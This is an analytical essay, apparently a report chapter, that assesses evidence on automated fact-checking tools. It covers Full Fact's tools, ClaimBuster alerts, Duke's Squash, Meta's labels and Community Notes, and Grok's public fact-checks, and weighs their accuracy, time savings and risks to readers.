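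The need to contact sources is a better reason to involve a journalist, but it applies only to some claims. When the evidence isn't public, someone has to ask for it, as the Ukrainian journalist did when she asked environmental experts whether a number was realistic. An agent could send the email, but officials may be less willing to answer a program than a reporter they know, and a reporter can hear hesitation and ask a follow-up question. Checking a doctored photo whose original is online doesn't require contacting anyone. Even when contact is necessary, this is a reason to involve a journalist only in gathering the evidence, since a model can read the expert's reply as well as anyone.

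Contested labels are harder to hand over to software. One of Caulfield's examples was a post with a picture of John F. Kennedy having a back brace fastened, which claimed that the brace had caused his death. The agent could not read SynthID, a hidden watermark in pictures from some AI tools, so Caulfield checked for it by hand and found that someone had made or edited the picture with AI. But Kennedy did wear a brace, and a medical review describes its role in his death as disputed. The finished check explained all of this without giving a one-word verdict, which is probably the best answer. A newsroom that uses labels would still have to choose between "False" for the picture and something milder for the story.

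Some newsrooms settle such cases by agreement. At one Polish organisation, everyone on the team has to agree before an article appears, because their different points of view make bias less likely. Asking the same model five times doesn't give the same protection, since its answers may share a bias. The team could still use a model as an extra critic, and it might be good at pointing out when two colleagues disagree about a definition rather than the facts. Organisations such as Full Fact and Italy's Pagella Politica avoid part of the problem by writing their verdicts as sentences, which a model could draft more safely than it could choose a label.

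A person who sees a suggested verdict may still accept it without checking. Schlichtkrull and colleagues cite research showing that people often follow wrong suggestions from AI tools in this way. Professional training doesn't always prevent this. They also cite a 2009 study which found that journalists' overreliance on search rankings had biased their published work. Explanations don't reliably help. In one experiment that Warren and colleagues describe, explanations made ordinary people more likely to follow a system when it was wrong. In another, explanations helped ordinary people, but not journalists, to identify false information. Other research suggests that explanations can reduce the problem if they are easy to verify, which favours short checks with links over long arguments.

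If this worry is justified, it also undermines the accountability argument, because an editor who approves 82 checks without really reading them is only formally accountable. The order of work may matter more than who has the final say. Check4Facts, a Greek organisation, runs its machine-learning tool only after its journalists have finished a check, and the tool sometimes suggests sources they had missed. The journalists form their own view first, so the tool can't sway it, but it also saves them no time on the initial research. Caulfield's method saves that time but risks letting the tool sway the journalists. A newsroom using it could measure this risk by adding a few deliberately wrong checks to each batch and counting how many its staff catch.

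## What the tools have contributed in newsrooms

Most of the evidence on what these tools do for newsrooms comes from the people who built them. The two best-documented cases are Full Fact's tools and the Tech & Check alerts. The alerts were daily emails in which the Duke Reporters' Lab sent American fact-checkers the claims that ClaimBuster had scored highest. The table lists the kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest.

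| Evidence | What it can show | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a test set | How often the software is right on chosen examples | Most tools |
| Counts of use | How many people have the tool and how much text it processes | Full Fact |
| Users' own reports | Whether people think the tool helps them | Full Fact, Duke, Chequeado |
| Published work that began with the tool | That the tool led to something readers saw | Full Fact, Duke |
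| Controlled comparison | How much difference the tool makes | Research prototypes only |

Accuracy ranks lowest because an accurate tool may still make no difference. For example, a matcher that finds 96% of the right fact-checks doesn't help a newsroom if its staff never open the alerts.

### Prototypes and test scores

The Spanish organisation Newtral and the Australian broadcaster ABC built ClaimCheck, a prototype for catching politicians who repeat false claims. The team chose to monitor tweets from all sitting politicians in Spain and Australia, as McKeon, Larraz and colleagues explain in *A starter pack of claim matching for fact-checking in five steps*. They wanted to save their newsrooms time by comparing the tweets with earlier fact-checks and sending alerts through Teams or Slack. The team doesn't seem to have published how many repeated claims the prototype caught or whether either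 newsroom kept using it.

Newtral later built FactFlow AI, which looks for misleading messages on Telegram. JournalismAI's *Newtral*, a case study from a programme at the London School of Economics, describes the tool as still in internal testing. The first version only showed fact-checkers suspicious messages. They found this useful, but they also wanted to know which messages someone had already checked. This is limited evidence that fact-checkers want claim matching, and the case study gives no figures on use or time.

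A newer Full Fact tool tracks about 300 promises the British government made at the 2024 election. It searches for news about each promise and summarises the results for a fact-checker. JournalismAI's case study *Full Fact* reports that the developers raised the tool's accuracy from 50% to 80%, but it doesn't explain what they scored. An early version treated a county council's hiring of 17 teachers as relevant to a national promise on education. Staff still have to review everything before publication.

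The tracker could still be worth having, because hours saved are the wrong measure if the alternative is no tracker at all. Other organisations had told Full Fact that they gave up on similar projects because tracking by hand took too much work.

### What the usage figures count

In February 2025, Full Fact reported that more than 40 fact-checking organisations in 30 countries were using its tools every day, in three languages. The tools processed about a third of a million sentences on a typical weekday and supported fact-checkers during 12 national elections in 2024. Two months earlier, Full Fact (2024) had counted 45 organisations in 26 countries for the year, 15 of them in Africa, so the figures are best read as approximate.

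The number of organisations is the more informative figure, because fact-checkers are short of time and dozens of newsrooms would probably not keep using a tool that wasted it. But an organisation counts as a user whether one person looks at the dashboard each morning or the whole team depends on it. A newsroom that renews a paid licence is also better evidence of the tool's value than one that accepts a free or subsidised licence.

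The sentence count measures how much text the software processes. Full Fact says that labelling claims by type reduces hundreds of thousands of sentences to tens of thousands, which is still far more than its staff could check. Poynter (2023) quoted Full Fact's Kate Wilkinson as saying that a $2 million grant from Google had helped raise the number of claims the tools identified from about 100 a day to 100,000. This gives the ranking model more claims to choose from, but it can't produce a thousandfold increase in fact-checks because the number of journalists has not changed.

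All of these figures come from the developer, and none has a comparison group, so they don't show what the same organisations would have found without the tools.

They may also be out of date, because Google withdrew its support in 2025. Nyariki (2025), in *The UK’s fact-checkers are sending their AI to help Americans cover elections*, reported that Full Fact had received more than £1 million from Google the year before, directly or through related funds. Full Fact was then offering American newsrooms subsidised licences and short training sessions so they could use its tools for the 2026 midterm elections. Lucas Graves told Nyariki that the tools were built for tracking and prioritising misinformation, which most newsrooms have little experience of doing. His is an informed outside opinion, but it concerns the plan rather than its results. Full Fact doesn't appear to have published figures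 yet on how American newsrooms used the tools in the midterms.

### What users report

The most detailed account from users comes from the Arab Fact-Checking Network, where more than 25 member organisations used an Arabic version of Full Fact's tools. Full Fact's *Strengthening Arab fact checking* (2026) gives the results of a survey that 15 of them answered before and after using the tools.

| What the organisations reported | Number out of 15 |
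|---|---|
| The tools greatly sped up their work and made claims easier to find | 13 |
| They could monitor more media outlets | 13 |
| They could check speeches live and publish soon afterwards | 12 |
| They could not check live at all before, but now could | 7 |
| The tools became their main way of monitoring and finding claims | 5 |

The organisations that answered may have been the keenest users. But even if none of the others benefited, 13 out of about 25 is roughly half, a respectable result for a new tool in a new language. A bigger problem is that the developer asked the questions, and the users presumably wanted to keep the tool.

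Before using the tools, only one organisation in the survey said that media monitoring usually took less than an hour a day. Afterwards, eight said they could extract claims in under an hour. The comparison probably overstates the change, because monitoring also includes deciding what to watch and reading around a story. The answers are also estimates from memory.

The seven organisations that began live fact-checking are more convincing evidence than estimates of time saved. People can easily misjudge how many minutes a tool saves them, but they know whether they were able to do something before. As with the tracker of government promises, the tools let people do work that they would not otherwise have done.

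The Arab organisations then lost access to the tools because of Google's cuts. The head of the group that leads the network said this sent fact-checkers back to slow manual work. The tools' contribution could now be measured by comparing how many fact-checks each organisation published before, during and after it had access. Other funding fell at about the same time, which could also have reduced output, but the comparison would still be better evidence than a survey.

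Reports from other users are brief. Before Nigeria's 2023 election, Kemi Busari, the editor of the fact-checking organisation Dubawa, told Poynter that he used Full Fact's tools to search for claims and identify people who persistently spread falsehoods. In Argentina, Chequeado built Chequeabot because its journalists were spending many hours picking out checkable sentences, according to *Caso Chequeado con IA 6* (2020). The program collected text from 25 media outlets, identified checkable claims and compared them with earlier fact-checks. Poynter (2018) reported that the team began its Monday meetings with the program's results. This is a good sign, but Chequeado had launched the program that same month, so it is little evidence of lasting use.

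### Fact-checks that began with an alert

In January 2018, former senator Rick Santorum said on CNN that a proposal by two senators would have put 10 million people on a path to staying in the United States. Glenn Kessler, who ran the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker, looked through the transcript and missed the claim. He found it in the next morning's Tech & Check email and published an explainer. He told Poynter that the claim "would have been lost to history" without ClaimBuster.

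One article is stronger evidence of what the tools have contributed than a third of a million sentences, because Kessler had already done the job by hand and could say exactly what the tool had added.

*The human touch in automated fact-checking* (Adair, Stencel and colleagues, 2019) traced 11 national fact-checks to the email alerts between January and August 2018. Seven appeared in the first three months, and the pace then fell even though more journalists were receiving the emails. During the midterm campaign, each email listed 50 claims, half from CNN and half from political tweets. If the emails went out every weekday with 25 to 50 claims each, they contained 4,000 to 8,000 claims over the whole period, and roughly one in 360 to 730 became a fact-check.

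The low rate matters more the longer the emails take to read. If reading them took five minutes a day, a newsroom that read every email would have spent about 13 hours on them by the end of August. The first seven articles came from three newsrooms. If those three had read every email and produced all 11, they would have spent between three and four hours reading for each claim they used. That is a lot of time when a typical article takes about a day.

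The journalists saved time by not reading all the emails. Angie Holan, then PolitiFact's editor, said she tended not to open them when she was busy and expected three quarters of each one to be of no interest. Eugene Kiely, director of FactCheck.org, skimmed them almost every day but read them most closely when work was slow. Kessler found the tweets too local. The lists also kept including remarks by CNN's own journalists, because the transcripts had errors and the network's online staff lists were out of date.

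This happened partly because the tools ranked claims poorly and partly because they didn't leave out the wrong speakers, a much simpler failure. "The more claims the better, always," Kiely said, and others also wanted many claims a day, without the clutter.

In September 2018, the lab tried a different kind of email for fact-checkers at the *News & Observer* in North Carolina. Each day, a journalist read ClaimBuster's top 50 claims from the state's politicians and deleted the irrelevant ones. She sometimes added claims that students had found, and explained why her choices might make good fact-checks. One October morning she sent two claims by a candidate for the state legislature, about voter identification and about hunting and fishing, and a reporter picked both the same day.

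Adair and colleagues conclude that alerts work better with a human editor. This is plausible, but the comparison covers only about seven weeks, and they don't say how many fact-checks the edited emails produced. The recipients also had more personal contact with the lab's staff and were covering one state in the middle of a campaign. The time the editor spent each day has to be subtracted from any time the emails saved. A current language model could probably do much of the editor's work, which was mostly removing irrelevant speakers and explaining why a claim mattered locally.

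By February 2025, fact-checkers at the Arabic-speaking organisations had published over 200 articles about claims they found with Full Fact's tools, and in one four-month period they published more than 145 with the tools' support. If 25 organisations shared that work equally, each published about one and a half such articles a month. That could be a large part of a small newsroom's output, but Full Fact doesn't report how many articles the organisations published in total, or how many of the claims they would have found without the tools.

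### Corrections

A correction is a better result than an article, because it reaches people who read the original mistake. Full Fact describes a case in which a newspaper had misreported a study of prostate cancer screening, and the tool that ranks claims by check-worthiness alerted a fact-checker to the story. The fact-checker contacted the study's author, who corrected the report and contacted a newspaper, which corrected its coverage.

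This correction began with a new claim, not a match to an earlier fact-check. Full Fact's main example of matching is the politicians' repeated claim about migrant numbers, but Full Fact doesn't say whether any of them corrected the record when asked.

In another case, Full Fact's tools alerted its fact-checkers to a claim that Britain has the 12th largest "female health gap" in the world, then helped them find out how widely others had repeated it. The ranking came from unreliable research that a wellness company had shared. Full Fact's *Annual Review 2025* lists the investigation among its notable successes against "zombie" claims, which keep coming back, and jointly credits its fact-checkers, tools and requests for corrections.

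Matching probably helps most with finding repeats of a claim, since a person would otherwise have to search hundreds of articles. But nobody can tell from success stories how often an alert leads to a correction. Full Fact could work this out from the number of matching alerts its staff confirmed, the number of corrections they then asked for, and the number they got. It may already have these counts.

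### Tests with journalists

The BBC tested a verdict-prediction tool with 11 of its journalists, who entered 67 claims of their own choosing. For each claim, the tool searched a collection of news articles and labelled the passages it found as supporting the claim, refuting it or merely being related to it. It then gave an overall verdict using the same three labels. *Automated Fact Checking in the News Room* (Miranda, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) reports how often the journalists agreed with the verdicts.

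| | Supports | Refutes | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The passage was relevant | 71% | 69% | 49% | 59% |
| The passage had the right label | 48% | 27% | 70% | 58% |
| The overall verdict was right | 56% | 26% | 31% | 42% |

Later papers sometimes overstate how well the tool did. Warren and colleagues cite the test as showing that the tool classified 59% of the claims accurately and that 58% of its evidence was relevant. Both figures describe the 488 passages, and the original paper is inconsistent about which is which. The tool's verdicts were accurate for 42% of the claims. When it rated a claim false, the journalists agreed only about a quarter of the time.

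The journalists still called it helpful and said it had a lot of potential. This is compatible with the scores, because someone who ignores the verdict can still use the passages. The developers had trained the model on FEVER's invented claims about Wikipedia, so it was poorly prepared for news. The journalists also asked for better handling of dates. Current models would do much better on the same claims.

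A larger study, *Explainable Automatic Fact-Checking for Journalists Augmentation in the Wild* (2025), collected only ratings from journalists. It describes a system that breaks a claim into ten questions, searches for answers and writes an article. 103 journalists, recruited through a website for paid research, rated the system's work on five claims. They found its summaries factually in line with those by human fact-checkers in 67% of the ratings, and at least as credible and rigorous in 81%.

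If both questions had the same number of answers, at least 14% of the ratings came from journalists who saw a factual difference and still found the program's summary as credible as the human one. They may sometimes have been right to prefer it. But the result is a reason not to treat an impression of credibility as a test of accuracy. The journalists did not check the claims themselves, so the study is evidence of users' opinions, however many it collected.

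In *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment with 406 lay people and 27 journalists. Each person judged eight news stories, first alone and then after seeing a truthfulness rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had simulated the system and deliberately made two of its eight ratings wrong. They randomly assigned people to see the rating alone, the rating with highlighted passages and a readability score, or the rating with a written explanation.

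| | Accuracy alone | Accuracy after seeing the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Journalists | 0.88 | 0.89 |

With written explanations, lay people did almost as well as journalists. The journalists rated the explanations as useful, but the explanations did not measurably change their accuracy. The journalists were less likely than lay people to follow the two wrong ratings. *Beyond Transparency* similarly reports that explanations made such systems seem more useful and clearer but did not consistently improve people's performance.

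The experiment leaves open whether AI can help journalists judge a story. The journalists got about seven of the eight stories right on their own, while the simulated system got six, so they had little to learn from it. A system more accurate than the journalists might well improve their results. Each group also had only eight to ten journalists, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

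Everyone saw an AI rating before the second judgement, so some of the lay people's improvement could have come from thinking about the story twice. People also wrote the explanations, so the study tested what good explanations could do rather than what software produced at the time.

### Whether the tools save time

No published study appears to have properly measured how much time any of these tools saves professional fact-checkers, and there seems to be no randomised trial. Adair and colleagues say the 2018 alerts saved journalists considerable time, but their evidence is article counts and interviews. Kessler was more careful when he told Poynter, "If it saves 15 minutes of scrolling through transcripts, it's a great tool."

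The closest thing to a direct comparison is very weak. *aedFaCT* (2023) describes a browser extension that finds expert opinions and research on health news. Three of the paper's co-authors, who had not helped to build it, investigated 20 articles in their usual way and then again with the extension. All three agreed that the extension was faster, but they already knew the articles when they used it, and they judged its speed by impression rather than measuring it.

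In another experiment, AI help made fact-checking slower. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that raters, who were not journalists, took longer on each task with every form of help tested. They took longest when they saw only search results, perhaps because they read them carefully. The extra time may be useful if people use it to read evidence they would otherwise have missed.

The system that the 103 journalists rated took 15 to 16 minutes to process each claim on an ordinary laptop. A newsroom would also need to know how long a journalist takes to review the result and how often the journalist has to start again.

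If faster monitoring saved one journalist an hour a day, the five hours gained each week would allow roughly one extra article every week and a half, assuming an article takes about one working day. An hour is optimistic for an email that saves 15 minutes, but plausible for someone who transcribes speeches by hand. This is a real gain for a small team, though much smaller than the increase from 100 claims a day to 100,000 might suggest. Larger savings would have to come from research and writing, so overnight checks like Caulfield's could matter more than better alerts if people can review them quickly.

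A proper trial would need to count errors as well as minutes. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on AI and work in general, argues that time saved means little without the number of extra errors that get through. It combines the two in a "break-even defect cost", which in its simplest form is:

break-even cost of an error = time saved / extra errors that get through

If a tool saves a newsroom 20 hours a month but lets two more errors into print, it is worth using only if each error takes the newsroom less than 10 hours to deal with. A published correction might take less than that, while a lawsuit would take far more. Errors also harm readers, and the newsroom's hours don't include that harm.

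The researchers would have to choose their measure of time before the trial. *Counting the Bandages* reanalyses a study by the research organisation METR, in which software developers did some of their tasks with AI and some without. The estimated slowdown with AI is 19% or 24%, depending on which average one calculates from the same 246 tasks. AI could have helped with anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks, because nobody can observe how long the same task would have taken the other way.

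Alerts would be easier to test than most tools because a newsroom can withhold them. A program could delay a random half of its alerts by a day, while staff recorded which repeated claims they noticed on their own and how long they spent looking. If staff found nine in ten of the claims in the delayed alerts without help, the program would be saving them some searching but adding few new finds. If they found only one in ten, they could not have requested most of the corrections that followed its alerts without it.

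## Verdicts that reach the public without a journalist in between

A journalist who gets a bad match in an alert can delete it in a few seconds. When software shows the same match to the public, viewers have to work out for themselves that the verdict is about a different claim. The Duke Reporters' Lab, which ran the Tech & Check emails, spent four years trying to show matched verdicts on live video.

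### Squash

The lab's program, Squash, sent audio clips from a speech or debate to Google's speech-recognition service, which transcribed them. ClaimBuster then removed the sentences without a factual claim. A search program compared the rest with published fact-checks, which it found through their ClaimReview markup. When it found a match, a summary of the fact-check appeared on screen within seconds of the politician speaking.

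The team first ran Squash live during the 2019 State of the Union address. Bass Connections, the Duke programme through which students worked on it, put its accuracy at 65% to 80%. If this refers to the matches, 20% to 35% of them were wrong. In the first test, Squash matched a sentence by Donald Trump about men walking on the moon with a fact-check about the bureaucracy of getting a road permit. Both contained the word "years". The transcription was also poor. When a speaker at the 2020 Democratic convention mentioned a "powerful storm that swept through Iowa", the transcript began with "Armpit sweat".

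A plausible mismatch is more harmful than the road permit, which few viewers would take seriously as a verdict on the moon landings. The format made plausible mismatches likely even when the software was right, because each summary stayed up for 15 seconds so that people could read it, and by then the candidates might have made two more claims. Adair pointed out that viewers could not tell whether "False" referred to what Joe Biden had said about immigration or to what Trump had said. The lab labelled the pop-ups "Related fact-check" because it could not guarantee that the old claim and the new one were the same.

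The lab then put people back into the process by building Gardener, an interface in which an editor sees the possible matches and picks the best one or rejects them all. People would "make the final call", the lab wrote in Nieman Lab. The team tried the software and editors together at the 2020 party conventions, according to Poynter. The editor's job is much easier than a fact-checker's, because deciding whether two sentences make the same claim takes seconds and usually requires no research. Nobody could check newly predicted verdicts that quickly.

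Gardener was no use when Squash found no matches to approve. During one Biden news conference, Squash found only two matches in more than an hour. The team estimated that it needed dozens of fact-checks on one candidate, across a broad range of topics, which ruled out state and local events. The lab ended the project in 2021. Today's speech recognition and matching would remove most of the comic errors, but Squash would still have nothing to show for much of a speech.

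### One reply or a thousand labels

Tiplines avoid the problem of timing because they reply to someone who has asked about a particular message. Maldita.es and newsrooms that use Meedan's software can reply automatically on WhatsApp with a fact-check they have already published. The large embedding model that Magomere and colleagues tested scored 0.64 on Meedan's messages, so a tipline that always sent the top result would have been wrong at least 36% of the time, even though every message in the test had a matching fact-check. A tipline therefore needs a minimum match score for automatic replies, and staff to handle the messages that fall below it.

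A wrong reply of this kind is fairly easy to notice, because the person knows what they asked and can compare it with the claim in the fact-check. The reply reaches only that person, which limits the harm but means that nobody else can report the mistake.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses matching on a much larger scale. After a fact-checker has rated a post, software looks for copies and near-copies and gives them the same label. Nobody asked for these posts to be checked, and the people who wrote them may object. If the software finds 1,000 apparent copies of a debunked picture and 1% of those posts make a different claim, ten posts get the wrong label without a fact-checker having examined them. One of the ten may have shared the picture to point out that it was fake, and a match needs the strict definition to exclude that post. The label can do more than embarrass people,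 since Meta bans advertisements that include content fact-checkers have rated false, altered or missing context.

Meta reports on its work against misinformation to the European Union twice a year, most recently in its *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* report for the second half of 2025. According to the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026), the reports published in March 2026 were the first since the code was formally recognised under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. But a count of labelled posts measures only the reach of the labels. Estimating how many labels are wrong would require the number that Meta removed after complaints or, better, a random sample that people had checked by hand.

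The code remains voluntary, so whether the labels stay depends mostly on Meta. Public authorities play little part in this. Facebook's August 2025 transparency report lists 1,965 orders from authorities in EU countries to act against illegal content, and Meta (2025) classed none of them as misinformation.

Meta seems increasingly unwilling to rely on professional fact-checkers. After ending its American fact-checking programme, it introduced Community Notes, a system developed by X, formerly Twitter. Volunteers write short notes under misleading posts, other volunteers rate them, and a note appears only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. In September 2026, Meta began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. It wants them to become its standard way of adding context, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking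 with Community Notes* (2026). The board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, urged the company to keep professional fact-checking as well. The fact-checking programme was still running outside the United States in September 2026, but Bell (2026), in *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried*, reported that Meta was suggesting its work with fact-checkers could end.

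Meta reports more than 1.4 million Community Notes contributors in the United States and more than 50,000 notes in a year and a half. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, calculated that this is about one note for every 28 contributors. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found notes on only 3% of the Instagram posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. This comparison favours the fact-checkers because it ignores notes on posts they never looked at.

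### Asking Grok

On X, anyone can tag the chatbot Grok under a post and ask whether the post is true, and Grok answers in public without an editor or rater approving the answer. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand counted 1.67 million English-language requests for fact-checks to Grok and a rival, Perplexity, between February and September 2025.

Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, studied a sample of 29,294 posts that users asked Grok to verify in January and February 2026. They also looked at what Community Notes did with the same posts.

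| | Grok | Community Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Posts with a recorded answer or a displayed note | 24,439 (83%) | 968 (3%) |
| Typical delay | 59 seconds after the question | 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok |
| Approval before the public sees it | None | Raters who usually disagree |
| Can tell readers that a post is accurate | Yes | No |

The last row matters because claim matching, however good, can rarely reassure someone who doubts an accurate post, whereas a chatbot can at least attempt an answer. Where Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% of the posts true. Volunteers also wrote 2,981 notes saying that posts in the sample were accurate, but X's rules do not allow such notes to appear. Archives of fact-checks have a similar gap. Wack and Warren calculated that only 8% of the verdicts in a collection from 39 fact-checking organisations were "true".

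Grok's accuracy is hard to establish. In the first version of their study, Renault and colleagues found that Grok agreed with human fact-checkers on 54.5% of a sample of 100 posts, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other on 64.0%. A later version, which Wack and Warren cite, used 188 posts and found agreement of 57.9% and 59.3%, so Grok agreed with the fact-checkers almost as often as they agreed with each other. But matching that figure is not much of an achievement when three professionals agree only about 59% of the time, and the test doesn't measure whether Grok's errors were worse than theirs. The study also used Grok 3, which is now an old model.

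Some of the clearest failures have come during wars, when a chatbot that answers within a minute may do so before reliable reports appear. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed about 130,000 posts and found inaccurate and contradictory answers. Nine months later, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* reported that Grok again gave false information to users who asked it to check posts. Full Fact found similar errors that spring.

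Grok did better on some questions about Iran that fact-checkers had already answered. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) examined a year of Grok replies that mentioned Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking organisation that had published 92 fact-checks and investigations in 40 days of the war. Some of the replies were accurate and cited Factnameh's work. Some of the "AI fact-checks" the public reads are therefore human verdicts that a chatbot has found and reworded. The sample can't show how often Grok relies on fact-checkers, because it includes only replies that mention one.

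Users often cannot tell which kind of answer they received. Only 30.4% of the answers in Wack and Warren's sample named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest cited no evidence. Readers who are given a link to Factnameh can check whether the article is about the same video, which they can't do if the answer only says "reports confirm this."

### Notes that AI writes and volunteers approve

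X opened Community Notes to AI writers in September 2025. The rule for displaying a note stayed the same, so volunteers decide which notes are displayed, a job that Gardener gave to one editor. AI writers produced an average of 11% of the notes displayed in December and about 18% in early January, according to Indicator's *Grok, is this true?*. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reported that eight of them wrote 50.3% in the first three weeks of May 2026.

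*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest AI writer, which comes from X's own Community Notes team. First, a model predicts which posts are likely to get a helpful note. Two versions of Grok then research the post and draft notes, or write nothing if the post needs no note or the sources are too weak. Other models reject weak drafts. One compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited pages, so a note saying a picture is out of context has to cite a page showing that same picture. After publication, another model checks the incoming ratings every minute and deletes notes that look likely to fail. In June 2026, this system wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that raters found helpful.

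Two other studies compared AI notes with human ones and seem to contradict each other.

| Study | AI notes displayed | Human notes displayed | Which human notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute, September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% | All of them |
| Li and Bakker, November 2025 to January 2026 | 13.1% | 18.0% | Those on posts their AI writer also covered |

*AI Writers on Community Notes*, by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, covers 24 AI writers. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) tested one they had built, which wrote 1,614 notes. AI writers receive posts that users have already flagged as misleading, and human notes on such posts also do about twice as well as usual. Much of the advantage in the first row therefore comes from the choice of posts, which largely explains the contradiction.

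Li and Bakker's AI writer was also at a disadvantage, because it could start only after enough users had flagged a post. Its notes came later and collected fewer ratings, a median of 22 against 51 for human notes. When the researchers counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher. Of the direct comparisons by the same rater, 71% were ties, and the AI note won 54.4% of the rest. The AI notes were also far cheaper to produce in quantity.

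Raters judge whether a note is helpful, which differs from whether it is accurate. They praised AI notes for good sources more often than they praised human notes. Among the critical ratings, they marked both kinds "incorrect" about equally often (24.0% against 22.6%). The complaint that most distinguished AI notes was that they were unnecessary (36.6% against 25.7%). Often the program had taken a joke or an opinion literally, which is an error in choosing which claims to check rather than in judging whether they are true.

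X's own AI writer is a further reason for caution, because Miller and colleagues trained parts of it on what raters had liked before. This should make its notes clearer and more neutral, but it could also make a wrong note more convincing, and raters would then be less likely to catch it. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which 97% of the examined notes on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, but those notes were written before AI writers joined. Repeating the study with AI notes would be more useful than comparing helpfulness scores again.

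AI notes also cite professional fact-checkers, though most of their citations are to other sources. Li and Bakker's AI writer cited Snopes in 3.9% of its notes, compared with 0.7% for human volunteers. The R Street Institute lists AFP Fact Check and PolitiFact among the AI writers' main sources, along with news agencies. When an old rumour returns, a note that links to the Snopes article is claim matching with a better explanation. Such notes will get harder to write if fewer people produce fact-checks.

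In the R Street Institute's data, the median wait for an approval decision was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 for human ones, so faster writing had hardly shortened it. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites earlier findings that notes appeared after roughly 80% of a post's engagement had happened, and proposes publishing some notes by precedent. X could reach most of that audience by letting the AI publish directly, but it would lose the only check on the notes. An editor with a Gardener-style screen could take under a minute to approve a note that cites a matching fact-check. A note that rests on new research needs someone to follow the links, which volunteers do unpaid.

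There may also be fewer volunteers to ask. According to Indicator, a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou found that requests, notes, ratings and contributors all fell below the earlier trend in the three months after Grok's launch. Other things were happening on X at the time, and *@Grok Is This True?*, which reports a similar fall, does not claim that Grok caused it. But someone who gets an answer in a minute has less reason to wait for a note or write one.

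### What readers believe

The best-known experiment on readers used an early ChatGPT. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 40 political headlines, half true and half false, to more than 2,000 Americans. One group judged whether the headlines were accurate, and another said whether they would share them. Within each group, the researchers randomly assigned people to see no fact-checks, ChatGPT's fact-checks or human ones, or to choose whether to see ChatGPT's.

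ChatGPT labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines false. Of the 20 true headlines, it labeled three true and four false, and gave an uncertain verdict on the other 13. Overall, its fact-checks did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, while the human fact-checks did. People became less likely to believe the true headlines it had labeled false, and more likely to believe the false headlines it was uncertain about.

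This is now mainly evidence about a weak model. It marked 13 of the 20 true headlines "unsure", so readers could learn little from it about which news to trust. The result still shows that a model with 90% accuracy on false claims can harm readers' judgment of true ones, and a test made up mostly of false claims would have missed that harm.

Renault and colleagues ran a similar but not identical experiment with newer chatbots and 1,592 Americans. The chatbots' answers made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. Participants' reactions divided along party lines when they knew an answer came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. People can therefore reject a correct verdict because of who owns the chatbot, as partisan readers have long done with verdicts from newsrooms.

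Chae and Tewksbury (2024), in *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, tested whether readers discount a verdict because a machine was involved. In three experiments with 3,978 people, they told some readers that AI had written the fact-check and others that AI had retrieved a human one. The fact-checks still helped people tell true from false. This is good news when the software is right, but it also suggests that an "AI" label will do little to protect readers when the software is wrong.

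### Which mistakes people can catch

A wrong match attaches a sound verdict to the wrong claim. Readers can often catch the error by comparing the claim they have just seen with the one that was fact-checked, provided the software shows both. They need no research to spot the mismatch in the example of the moon and the road permit. Noticing that a fact-check of "inflation is 2.5%" dates from another month takes more care, and many people won't look. They may also trust the verdict more because it carries the name of a real newsroom, which then gets blamed for something it never said.

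When a prediction is wrong, the verdict itself is wrong, and the reader has no second claim to compare it with. To catch the error, the reader has to follow the sources, if there are any, or repeat the check. Asking the AI twice can help, because its answers may differ. Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, watched 22 people check statistical claims with AI tools and the underlying data, and found that their trust fell when the AI's outputs were inconsistent. Most people who ask Grok on X never see such an inconsistency. In *Asking Grok*, a study of 169,137 exchanges, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) found that 76.8% of users had called on Grok just once, and that its replies rarely reached anyone but the person who asked, so few others could object.

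A wrong match is also easier to correct. Someone removes the link, and the fact-check remains correct for the claim it was written about. If the original fact-check was wrong, matching will have copied the error to every linked post, but the same links can be used to update them all. A chatbot writes each answer afresh, so correcting one reply doesn't help the next person who asks. A published fact-check that the chatbot can find sometimes does help, as Full Fact observed when models changed their answers after its articles appeared.

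The hardest error to notice is a false post marked true, because neither the writer nor a reassured reader has a reason to complain, as the writer of a true post marked false would. Matching posts to earlier fact-checks seldom produces this error, because so few published verdicts are "true". Chatbots have far more opportunities to make it, since about half of Grok's clear verdicts were "true". Complaints will therefore miss many of the errors that matter, and a company that wants to find them has to check a random sample of the "true" answers itself.
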